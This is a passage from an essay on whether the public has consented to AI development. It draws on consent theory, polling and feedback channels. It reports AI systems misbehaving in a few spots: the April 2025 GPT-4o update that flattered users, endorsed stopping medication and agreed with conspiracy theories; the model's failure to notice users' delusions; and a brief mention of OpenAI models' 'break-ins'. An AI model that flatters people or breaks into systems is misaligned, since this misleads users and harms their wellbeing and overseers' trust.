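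The board members' silence counts as consent because they know that the chairman wants their consent, they know how to object, and they have a reasonable period in which to do so and can tell when it is over. Simmons adds that objecting must be reasonably easy and must not harm the objector too much. Silence would mean nothing if a member could object only by doing a perfect back handspring, or if the chairman, as local magistrate, sent objectors to prison. Ordinary awkwardness doesn't invalidate consent, so a member who keeps quiet for fear that the chairman won't give him a lift to the station has still consented.

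Simmons rejected Locke's argument from residence because of the requirements about the ease and consequences of dissent. He wrote in 1976 that they show why "continued residence in a state cannot be taken as a sign of consent" (quoted in IAPSS's *Tacit consent, individual will and political obligation*). In his 1979 book he raised another objection, which is probably more damaging. Locke wanted a sign of consent that every citizen of a good state would have given, but if residence is that sign, the citizens of every tyranny give it too. A similar problem arises for anyone who infers consent to a technology from people continuing to live in a society that has it, since by that standard the public also consented to lead in petrol.

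Applied to technology, these arguments give a fairly strict test. What a person does, or fails to do, counts as consent to a developer's action only if:

1. the person knows that the conduct gives permission, and what it gives permission for;
2. the person knows enough about the likely effects to decide;
3. the person has a reasonably easy way to refuse, and knows how long the chance lasts;
4. refusing would not cost the person a great deal;
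5. refusing would make a difference to what happens to that person;
6. the person can withdraw the permission later, at least for whatever the developer does next.

The fifth condition, which comes from Hume, is the hardest to meet for effects that people can't avoid. Whether using AI products could pass the test is a separate question that depends on what users know and what alternatives they have.

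Some philosophers would relax the test. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, drops residence and defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a lawyer might, as a reasonable presumption that people have actually consented, which evidence can overturn. Both proposals are more plausible than Locke's claim that travelling on a highway counts as consent to the government, but neither helps AI companies much. Davis's presumption would fail for anyone who objects, and many people object to AI loudly. On Cíbik's definition, the amount of open opposition would matter a good deal, so a developer could not just treat silence as consent from people who barely know the technology exists.

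Simmons also explains why the looser idea is tempting. He distinguishes acts that are a "sign of consent" from acts that "imply consent" without being consent. Some of the latter show that a person would have agreed if asked. Some would be pointless unless the person was ready to agree. Others bind a person as if he had agreed, just as someone who joins a baseball game has to accept the umpire's decisions without having promised to. Someone who praises ChatGPT and depends on it daily may well have shown that he would have agreed if asked, and perhaps owes OpenAI fair treatment in return, but he has not authorised the company to do anything.

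### One decision for everyone

A garden's owner can refuse to let neighbours through without stopping other owners from allowing it. Releasing a powerful AI system, however, changes the world for everyone, whether or not they use it. If everyone's consent were necessary, any one person could stop the release, and the same rule would have stopped vaccination programmes and power stations. It would also allow someone to block the system without consulting the people who badly want it.

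Locke called the consent of every individual "next to impossible", because illness and business keep people away from assemblies and those who attend disagree. He thought a state that always needed unanimity would collapse almost immediately, so he required it only at the founding, when everyone agrees to form one community. After that, the majority decides for all.

The majority's right to decide comes only from that first agreement. Simmons points out that without it the doctrine contradicts itself, since some people would be under a government only because others had consented to it. Users and non-users of a product have never agreed to let the larger group decide for both, so OpenAI's billion users could not consent for everyone else even if they all wanted to.

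A less demanding idea, which political theorists call the all-affected principle, is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, though not a veto. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, says the principle rests on a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. He adds that the principle often conflicts with the standard view of who belongs in a democracy.

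The all-affected principle is hard to make precise. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, list some of the questions it has to answer, such as whether it protects any interest or only especially important ones, and whether a decision must actually affect people or only possibly affect them. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, pointed out that choosing voters by who is affected is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda might affect, which would give practically everybody in the world a say in practically everything.

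Many people take this result as a refutation of the principle. Theorists wanted it to set the boundaries of a democracy, which it can't do if it includes everyone. It also doesn't explain why someone barely affected by a decision should have the same vote as someone who loses their livelihood. For most technologies, these objections seem partly right to me, since a product like a new kettle doesn't need a worldwide vote.

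The objections succeed against using the principle for ordinary products, but they lose much of their force for AGI. Its developers expect it to change nearly everyone's life, so including nearly everyone is no longer absurd. The practical difficulty remains because the world has no electorate, and officials who answer only to Americans can decide what people in other countries use. In mid-2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls to keep foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both for a while, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

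### Who authorises the labs

In *AGI and Democracy* (2023), Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, ask who gave AI companies the authority to pursue AGI at all. (The cover is dated March 2023, but the text looks back on that whole year.) They argue that in a democracy the people are sovereign, and that AGI could change economies and politics more than any earlier invention. AGI is not inevitable, they say, because people are choosing to build it. At present a few people at a few companies make that choice, which Lazar and Pascal call "self-evidently undemocratic".

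Some critics think the public debate has focused too much on guardrails, meaning rules that make AI less harmful, and has skipped the question of whether to build AGI. They want a "democratic greenlight" before the guardrails. They cite human cloning as evidence that societies can decline a technology. They also argue that company consultations cannot provide this greenlight, because the company still chooses the agenda and decides where comments are welcome.

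Lazar and Pascal raise an unusual worry about gradualness. If AGI turns out to be better than people at governing, people will be tempted to let it carry out their rules, then write them, and finally choose their priorities. Lazar and Pascal describe this as an absent-minded walk, in which nobody needs to seize power. If they are right, a series of steps that each seemed convenient could leave a public unable to authorise anything.

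Lazar and Pascal's argument is weakest where it relies on the word "self-evidently". Companies make many choices that change other people's lives without a vote, and most supporters of democracy accept this, so Lazar and Pascal need to explain why AGI is different. Their best answer is its scale, particularly its threat to democratic government. They say less about what the green light would be, which matters because a referendum, an act of Congress and a licence from a regulator would give the decision to very different people.

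### A drug trial and a chatbot launch

Drug trials are a form of gradual release that does include consent. Researchers typically first give a new drug to a few dozen people, mainly to learn whether it is safe and at what dose. If the results are good enough, they test it on a larger group of patients, and then on hundreds or thousands, comparing them with people who receive another treatment or a placebo. OpenAI's reasoning about learning from each step applies to these trials almost word for word.

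The permission, however, comes from other parts of the trial. An ethics committee reviews the plan. Each volunteer reads about the known risks, signs a form and may leave at any time. In large trials, independent monitors usually examine the results as they come in and can recommend stopping under rules the researchers wrote beforehand. A regulator decides whether the company may sell the drug. Without the forms, the committee and the regulator, the phases would be a careful experiment on people who had not agreed to take part.

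| Safeguard | Phased drug trial | Chatbot launch |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled volunteers | Yes | Users sign up for a product; nobody enrols the other people it affects |
| Disclosure | Known risks, in writing, to each volunteer | General warnings to the public |
| Freedom to leave | Yes, at any time | Users can stop; other people cannot opt out of the effects |
| Stopping rules | Written in advance, with outside monitors in large trials | Companies write and apply their own |
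| Outside regulator | Yes, with legal power to refuse | None for ChatGPT in 2022; some US government control by 2026 |

ChatGPT most resembled a clinical trial before its launch, when OpenAI was paying its early testers. After the launch, demand alone determined how quickly its use spread, whereas a drug company cannot move a drug from phase one to general sale just because it is popular.

The last row of the table has changed most. OpenAI first gave its GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners, after the Trump administration pressed it to stagger the release. Fortune reported in July 2026 that OpenAI released them to the public once the US government had approved. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including the commerce and treasury secretaries. The export controls on Anthropic's models show that the government could also compel a company. This government involvement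 is the best evidence against the claim that nobody outside the labs authorises anything, and critics of the labs tend to give it too little weight.

It still differs from drug regulation. A drug regulator works under a law that specifies what evidence it must demand, while Altman described a negotiation. CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, its account of a November 2025 broadcast, that Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to test for safety. Congress had still passed no AI law by October 2026. The green light also concerned the release of a finished model, whereas Lazar and Pascal are interested in the decision to build it.

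A defender of OpenAI can fairly object that chatbots differ from drugs. A drug trial measures effects on the people who take the drug, but a chatbot's effects on schools or jobs may appear only when millions use it, so a trial of 3,000 volunteers would not reveal them. Slow approval also harms patients who needed the drug sooner. But if the important effects fall on whole societies, individual users cannot consent to them on everyone's behalf, which strengthens the case for a public decision.

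### Inventors without a mandate

In November 2025 Anderson Cooper of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied. Rogelberg (2025) reports the exchange in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*. Amodei said he was uncomfortable with a few companies and people making decisions about AI, and that this was one reason he had always favoured "responsible and thoughtful regulation". CBS News reported that in the same broadcast he agreed that "it is an experiment" and said Anthropic was trying to put guardrails on it.

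Amodei concedes that he has no mandate but does not conclude that he should stop. He proposes that somebody with a mandate set the rules, which is public authorisation in roughly the sense of the council and the footpath. Altman gave a different answer in the Carlson interview, as Fortune reported: "The person you should hold accountable is me." People can take him to court or cancel their subscriptions, but they cannot vote him out.

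An easy reply to Cooper's question is that nobody elected Gutenberg or the inventors of the telephone and the web either. Societies have mostly let people invent things without permission, left customers to decide whether to buy them, and relied on courts to compensate anyone who got hurt. Legislators could step in when that wasn't enough, as they did with speed limits and driving licences. If inventors had needed a mandate, frightened majorities could have blocked many inventions that their grandchildren were glad to have.

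Such a rule would also tend to favour companies that are already rich. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) complains that Amodei wants the kind of regulation Anthropic can afford. Rogelberg reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening legislators into regulating openly published models out of existence. Both may be right about who would gain, but a rule that benefits Anthropic can still be a good one.

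Defenders of the permissive view also have a more philosophical argument. On Simmons's definition, consent is necessary only when someone wants to act in an area that is normally yours. A company that trains a model on its own computers and sells it to willing customers does not seem to be doing that. If someone later uses the model to empty your bank account, the thief needed your permission, but arguably the company did not. Elected legislators know what the companies are doing and have easy ways to object. Their silence therefore comes closer to meeting Simmons's conditions than an ordinary citizen's does, although there is no deadline after which it counts as consent.

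This view works well for most inventions, but it depends on courts being able to remedy harm afterwards. That requires a victim who can sue, a cause the victim can prove and a defendant who can pay. Fraud often meets those conditions. The gradual loss of a profession does not, because no particular company wronged any particular worker. Nor does a disaster that killed millions, because no company could pay the damages. AI companies can therefore reasonably rely on the permissive view for everyday harms, but hardly at all for the largest ones.

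### Altman on accepting "some bad things"

In October 2026, an interviewer on a Politico podcast asked Altman how his position on AI rules differed from Amodei's. He answered that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and "people having the agency". The remark seems less careless in the context reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*. Altman said that nobody could prevent every hack and scam without severely restricting access, and he expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He argued that shutting people out could also go horribly wrong, because they would lose power and agency over the future that they ought to have. He wanted the world to accept "bounded risks" that "we understand", but not catastrophic ones.

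Altman said that the world should accept these harms, which is a recommendation and not a claim that it has consented to them. He can't accept them on other people's behalf. A pensioner who loses her savings to an AI-written scam may never have used AI, and the benefits that outweigh her loss mostly go to other people.

Altman's position is stronger under the permissive view. Nobody expects telephone companies to prevent all telephone fraud, and a society that demanded zero harm from new tools would have very few of them. Altman is also right that restricting access leaves some people worse off, and nobody asks for their consent either. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a weaker one against a delay or a safety test, since a company that hasn't yet released a product has taken nothing from anyone.

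Altman's argument about agency treats two kinds of control as one. He wrote in the 2026 principles that he would rather see power decentralised among people than held by a handful of companies, and that OpenAI therefore wants to put truly general AI in as many hands as possible. In August, SiliconANGLE reported, he told a podcaster that the right approach was "for people to deeply control the future". Access gives people more control over their own work and plans, but it doesn't give them a say in what OpenAI does, just as buying a car gives someone more freedom to travel but no extra say over where the government builds the next motorway. Only a say in OpenAI's decisions resembles consent to them.

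The two views nearly agree on catastrophic risk, because Altman himself says the world should not accept it. Somebody then has to decide which risks are bounded. That summer's break-ins by OpenAI's models give outsiders some reason to doubt that the company always understands its risks in advance. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has proposed a regulator, modelled on the one for American aviation, that could block or reverse a release. OpenAI had by then backed a California law that makes companies publish safety plans and report any loss of control, and its president, Greg Brockman, had signed voluntary standards at the White House. The public learns more about the risks through the law and the standards, but a company can meet both and still decide for itself which risks everyone else will bear.

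## Whether using AI products amounts to consent

AI companies decide which risks everyone else will bear, but perhaps people accept those risks when they use the companies' products. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion article, complains that OpenAI and Anthropic have never asked people whether they want chatbots. A defender of the companies could answer that they ask every day by offering a product anyone may decline, and that an enormous number of people accept. OpenAI does not argue this in the texts that set out its policy, although it is the most direct argument that releasing a system can gain the public's permission for it.

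### A billion users

Most of ChatGPT's roughly one billion users signed up voluntarily and can easily stop using it, but many have kept coming back. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 53% of American voters use an AI tool at least once a week, which is too often to be explained by curiosity alone.

Economists call the preferences people show through their choices "revealed preferences", and tend to trust them more than answers to pollsters. People lose nothing by telling a pollster that AI is dangerous, but they lose time and convenience by giving it up. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 American adults conducted in March, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, but only 27% had never used it. So at least a quarter of adults must have both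 used AI and expected it to do them more harm than good. On the revealed-preference view, these people either don't quite believe their own answer or have decided that the help is worth the harm.

In *Human Action* (1949), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises discussed the comparison of the market to a democracy in which every penny is a ballot. In this comparison, consumers vote on what businesses should make by buying things, and a business that ignores them fails. Mises thought the market was in one respect the better democracy, because a minority that loses an election gets nothing, while people who like poetry can still buy it even if everyone else buys detective stories.

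The usual objection to treating purchases as votes is that rich people get more of them. Mises replied that consumers had made them rich, so their extra votes were the result of earlier voting. This doesn't work well for inherited money. Even where it does, success in selling shoes is a poor reason to give someone more say in how AI develops. A firm that buys AI for 50,000 employees outvotes all of them, and people on a free plan have no vote.

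His point about minorities also fails for AI, and this matters more. People who dislike detective stories can avoid them by not buying any, but not buying AI products doesn't let people avoid what they dislike about AI's effects on their profession. The market protects minorities only when customers get roughly what they bought and their purchases have little effect on anyone else.

Market uptake shows that many people find chatbots useful. The public has not rejected them, and a government that banned ChatGPT would be taking away something people had chosen for themselves. It is much less clear that these people have consented to anything beyond their own use.

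### What users know and what they agreed to

In a 2024 essay for the news site Vox, senior reporter Sigal Samuel wrote that the claim that using AI products proves consent was already common. In the section *Objection 1: "Our use is our consent"*, Samuel named nobody who makes the claim, but called it "very misleading" because consent normally means informed consent, free of coercion.

Samuel argued that much of the public doesn't know about AI's downsides. The essay's example is that generative AI uses so much energy that Google and Microsoft were going back on their climate pledges. This example is rather weak, because people need to know whatever might reasonably change their minds about consenting, and the developer's electricity use probably wouldn't change most chatbot users' minds.

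Ignorance of the larger risks is harder to dismiss. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) points out that the companies themselves warn of some chance that continued AI development will lead to human extinction. In the March Quinnipiac University poll, 34% of adults said they knew "just some" about AI and another 19% "hardly anything". They can tell whether a chatbot has written them a decent cover letter, but that doesn't put them in a position to accept a risk of extinction. They are also unlikely to think they are accepting one when they ask for the letter.

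Samuel also argued that people often use technology because they fear the consequences of staying away. Samuel would not be on X (formerly Twitter) if journalists weren't expected to be there. Kane (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* Kane thinks Silicon Valley's insistence that AI will be everywhere has pushed people to join in for fear of being left behind, with little idea of where it will take them.

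People can consent under some pressure. Most people take a job because they need the money, and their contracts still bind them. Pressure undermines consent only when it is severe enough to make refusal unreasonable. It plainly isn't that severe for someone who asks ChatGPT to plan a holiday, but it may be for someone whose colleagues all work twice as fast with AI. This part of Samuel's reply therefore applies to only some users, and nobody can tell how many from the total number of users.

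Samuel's best argument is that even if people consent to an AI system by using it, they don't consent to "the bigger project of building AGI". Samuel wrote that plenty of people want narrow AI (systems built for one task, such as translation), while most Americans, according to polls, don't want AGI.

The distinction is less clear than Samuel made it. ChatGPT has never been a narrow system, since the same model edits prose, writes code and discusses medical symptoms, and OpenAI has kept making it more general. A defender could say that people who moved to each new version have already accepted much of OpenAI's progress toward AGI. But they chose each version after OpenAI had built it. OpenAI had not asked them about the model it was then training, so their choice doesn't show whether they consented to that one.

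Buying a subscription doesn't amount to agreeing to the next model, even if, as the defender might add, subscriptions help pay for it and most subscribers could guess as much. Someone who buys bread every morning may likewise guess that the baker is saving for a factory without having agreed to the factory.

### People who never chose AI

A billion users is about an eighth of the world's population. Even in the United States, where adoption is high, 27% of adults told the Quinnipiac University Poll in March 2026 that they had never used AI tools, down from 33% in April 2025. In the same survey, 17% of adults said AI had no impact at all on their daily lives and about 3% gave no answer, so at least 7% must have felt some effect from AI without ever having used it.

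AI affects non-users partly through the data centres it runs on. *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control* (Daly, 2026) cites International Energy Agency figures showing that data centres' electricity demand rose 17% worldwide in 2025, while overall electricity demand rose 3%. Data centres do many things besides AI, but demand grew even faster at those focused on AI. In the March survey, Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use, concerns that people can have without using AI.

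AI products affect people who don't use them, so users can't give permission for everybody. This doesn't show that AI companies are doing wrong. Cars, airports and advertising also affect non-users, and most people don't consider them illegitimate.

Some people use AI without having chosen to. *Not everyone wants to use AI* (Bekele, 2025) describes Noella Williams, a social media coordinator who opposes AI because of its environmental impact. Her job, which she lost in July 2025, involved creating around 15 posts a day. Her employer encouraged her to write them with ChatGPT but never strictly required it, and she found it hard to avoid with so much work. A count of ChatGPT's users would not distinguish Williams from someone who was enthusiastic about using it.

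An employer can also leave people no choice about using AI. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 80% of Americans said they would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. If a firm introduced such a supervisor, its staff would become daily users of AI whether or not they were willing.

Bekele's other examples are AI overviews, the machine-written summaries that search engines put above their results, and AI features that companies switch on automatically in software people already have. People who type a question into a search engine may get an AI's answer without wanting one. They may tell a pollster that they have never used AI, while a company that counts everyone who sees a summary will report them as users. Neither the poll nor the company's count separates people who chose to use AI from people who came across it.

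Clearer notices and better settings would help a little, but Hester, a digital culture researcher quoted in Dazed's *Are we in a tech consent crisis?*, doubts that they would help enough. Hester studies these platforms for a living and still doesn't want to work through their legal terms. Hester thinks people expect more of "consent" than it can provide, and that they should demand more public control of technology companies instead of better forms to click. This argument is more persuasive for effects on a whole society than for personal data, where a well-designed refusal button can protect the person who presses it.

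### Why people use things they wish did not exist

Even well-informed people who choose freely can end up with something none of them wants. Suppose a teacher grades students against one another, and somebody offers them an AI tool that helps with essays. Let each student's position before the tool arrives be 0.

If everyone else uses the tool, a student who doesn't is worse off by 8, because the standard has risen and the student has fallen behind. Using the tool recovers 5 of that, leaving the student at −3, so the student sensibly uses it. Every other student reasons the same way, and the whole class ends up at −3. They would all have preferred that nobody had the tool, which would have left them at 0.

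An economist who looked only at sales would calculate a benefit of 5 per student, because each would pay up to 5 to keep the tool, even though each has actually lost 3. The students' choices show only that they prefer −3 to −8, because no student acting alone could choose 0.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested whether social media works like this. They asked more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake, how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using them. Then they asked what it would be worth to the participants if the other students deactivated too.

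According to a forum summary of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, the average user wanted $59 to quit TikTok while everyone else stayed, and $47 to do the same with Instagram. The same users would have paid $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 to have everyone leave Instagram, even though the usual measure would take the first two amounts to show that both platforms benefited their users a lot. In the classroom example, the $59 corresponds to the 5 that a student wins back by joining in, and the $28 to the 3 that everybody loses. The two TikTok amounts together imply that users considered being the only one off TikTok about $87 worse than a world without it.

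Students without accounts were also worse off because others used the platforms. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that these students would have paid $67 to have others deactivate TikTok and $39 to have them deactivate Instagram.

Not all users were in the trap. The forum summary puts the share of active users who were worse off because the platform existed at 64% for TikTok and 48% for Instagram. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a newsletter article on the 2024 version of the paper, puts the shares at 60% and 46%. On either set of figures, roughly half of Instagram's users were not worse off. The students were also guessing what a campus without these platforms would be like, and few of them had experienced one. And college students may care more than most people about what their friends are looking at.

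The experiment shows that a popular product can make most of its users worse off, but not that AI does. In the classroom example, the result depends on the loss of 8 that each student suffers from other people's use. If that loss were only 2, using the tool would still gain each student 5, and everyone would finish at +3. Bursztyn and colleagues measured how much other people's use mattered for TikTok and Instagram, but they didn't study chatbots.

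The answer is probably different for much of what people do with AI. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that users valued TikTok 33% more, and Instagram 24% more, when their peers were on it. A chatbot explains a blood test just as well when none of the user's friends use chatbots. The most common use in Quinnipiac's March survey was researching topics people were curious about (51%), and 20% had asked for medical advice. Neither use seems to do other people much harm.

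The trap is more plausible where people compete. If every applicant sends out 200 polished letters, no applicant gains much, and employers have to read them all. The same may be true of graded essays and advertising copy. In the same survey, 28% of adults had used AI to write something for them and 27% had used it for school or work. AI is probably a trap for some purposes and a plain benefit for others. The number of users doesn't show which, because a billion users could be at either +3 or −3.

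### What people tell pollsters

Purchases cannot show whether people want AI companies to continue at their present speed, so someone has to ask them. A customer can switch to a company they think is more careful, or stop using AI, but one person doing so doesn't change the pace of the industry.

The Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans several of the same questions in April 2025 and March 2026, so its results show how AI use and opinions of AI changed over the same period.

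| Share of US adults | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect more harm than good in daily life | 44% | 55% |
| Expect more good than harm in daily life | 38% | 34% |
| Expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 56% | 70% |
| Think government does too little to regulate AI | 69% | 74% |

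Use of AI and pessimism about it both rose. Most of the new pessimists may previously have had no opinion, since the share who gave no opinion on whether AI would do more harm than good fell from 18% to 11%. The pollsters interviewed different people each time, so the figures can't show that using AI made anyone more worried. But they are evidence against the idea that adopting AI makes people view it more favorably. By September, 53% expected more harm than good, about the same as in March.

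In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared. It had risen to 52% by August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025, although the share who had ever used ChatGPT roughly doubled between 2023 and 2025.

Americans are unusually worried about AI. When Pew asked the same question in 25 countries in spring 2025, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited and 42% felt both equally. In South Korea, only 16% were mainly concerned. American polls are therefore poor evidence of what the world thinks, even though the most important frontier labs are American and their products reach people almost everywhere.

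*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. In the survey, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, a view held by 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a second survey under that title, came out on 30 September. In it, 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% opposed this. The survey also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction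 to put safeguards in place.

Many Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt it will do so well, and neither party is widely trusted on the issue. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% trusted the Republicans more. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll of registered voters in which 63% had little faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly.

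### How much the polls can bear

Poll answers depend a good deal on the question. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a poll in which half of voters said AI was moving too fast. A couple of weeks later, 64% of adults said so in an AP-NORC poll. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach when the alternative was rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" is easy to agree with, but the mention of China may have increased support for rapid development, since 2 in 10 chose it and far fewer people say that AI is moving too slowly.

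The biggest difference is over a pause. In the Wall Street Journal's poll, 63% supported one. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options in September, only 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose slowing down. Many people who accept a pause when it is the only restriction offered seem to prefer slowing down. The Journal's question also combined development with data centres, so someone worried only about electricity bills could have said yes. For these reasons, the 63% is poor evidence that a majority wants AI research to stop, though it is good evidence of unease.

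Pollsters can also choose questions that suit a cause. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the nonprofit AI Policy Institute, reports that voters picked mandatory safety standards over every alternative they were offered. Asking people to choose between policies is better than asking whether they like safety. But the institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) explains that the respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. Weighting can't fully correct for how those people differ from other voters. The result deserves attention mainly because it agrees with polls that sampled people at random.

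About half of Americans say they know little about AI, so an AI company might object that most respondents don't understand what they are being asked about. But greater knowledge doesn't seem to make people calmer. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, against 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. In the first group, 12% were very excited about AI, against 3% in the second. Respondents rated their own knowledge, and some surely overrated it.

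A better test gives people the opposing arguments before asking what they think. Researchers at the University of Maryland (2025) found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of both still favoured five proposals then before Congress for regulating AI. That makes it harder to argue that people support regulation only because they haven't heard the case against it.

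Answering these polls neither gives nor withholds consent. A pollster who rings 2,140 people asks for their opinions, not their permission. Those who answer can't give permission on behalf of people who weren't called, and no AI company has to act on the result. The same is true of the polls Samuel cites against AGI. Even if 86% of Americans wanted faster development next year, that would show public approval without giving the companies permission.

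Polls are more useful against the weaker claim that using ChatGPT isn't consent but shows people would have agreed if asked. Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's executive director, told Samuel that voters are the right people to consult about the direction society should take, though not about the details of policy. Pollsters have now asked Americans about that direction, and the answers are fairly consistent. Most Americans use AI, and most want its makers to go more slowly and be held to safety standards set by someone else.

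## Whether feedback gives the public a say

AI companies can ignore opinion polls, but they pay close attention to some other feedback. OpenAI has withdrawn a model within days because of how people reacted to it, and it has asked people in 19 countries how its models should behave. So the public may be steering AI through feedback even though nobody asks its permission. Having a say is less than consenting, but it still requires that feedback can change the company's decisions, and it matters a lot which decisions those are.

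### Four channels

Feedback reaches an AI company in four main ways. The company can watch how people use its product. People can report problems. They can protest in public by posting, signing petitions or cancelling subscriptions. The company can also invite some people to answer questions.

| Channel | Who can speak | What they can say | Must the company answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage data | Users, often without realising it | That they liked an answer or came back for more | No |
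| Complaints and reports | Mostly users | That something specific went wrong | Usually not |
| Public protest | Anyone | Anything, including "stop" | No, though silence may cost it customers |
| Organised consultation | People the company recruits | Answers to the company's questions | Only if it promised to |

Protest is the only channel through which people can freely tell a company not to build something. It is also the hardest for a company to use, because engineers can't train a model on a protest as directly as they can on a million thumbs-up ratings.

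In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways unhappy customers can respond. They can leave (exit) or object (voice). Exit is easy and shows up in the sales figures, but the firm can't learn from it what went wrong. The firm can learn that from voice, which works best when the firm believes the person complaining might leave. Hirschman also noticed that easy exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality leave first and the firm stops hearing their complaints. Similarly, the people who distrust AI most don't use it, so they don't appear in the usage data.

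Exit also has limits. Hirschman's example was parents who move their child from a bad state school to a private one but still live among people educated at the bad school. Similarly, someone who cancels ChatGPT still lives with AI's wider effects and can influence them only through voice.

### The flattering update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts users' online complaints that the model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and agreed with conspiracy theories. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

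User feedback had also helped cause the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some of its expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

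So within about a week, OpenAI had both favorable usage data and public complaints about the same model. People probably enjoy flattery in a single answer but dislike discovering that the model flatters everyone. OpenAI had to choose which evidence to believe, and it wrote that interpreting feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". That is a sensible attitude for a company, but it also means that the company decides which feedback to act on.

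Dai and colleagues suspect that luck played a part. The flattery was funny, easy to screenshot and common to nearly everyone's conversations, so likes and reposts on X worked as a rough count of complaints. In the same period, people on Reddit described relatives whom long conversations with ChatGPT had drawn into "spiritual delusions". Those reports spread as individual stories, and OpenAI responded much more slowly. The delusions were also harder to fix, because many had begun before the April update and undoing it would not have ended them. In August 2025 OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion, and in October it published estimates of how many users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so Dai and colleagues' statement that no OpenAI blog post has explicitly addressed the problem is out of date.

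### The return of GPT-4o, August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, in which someone whom GPT-4o had helped through anxiety and depression called the launch a bait-and-switch. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some people cancelled their subscriptions. By Sunday Altman had said the model would return. On Tuesday he announced that it was back, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025).

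Complaints backed by the option to leave worked much as Hirschman would have expected. Subscribers, who could complain and cancel, got the model back, but people on the free plan had no subscription to cancel and did not get it back.

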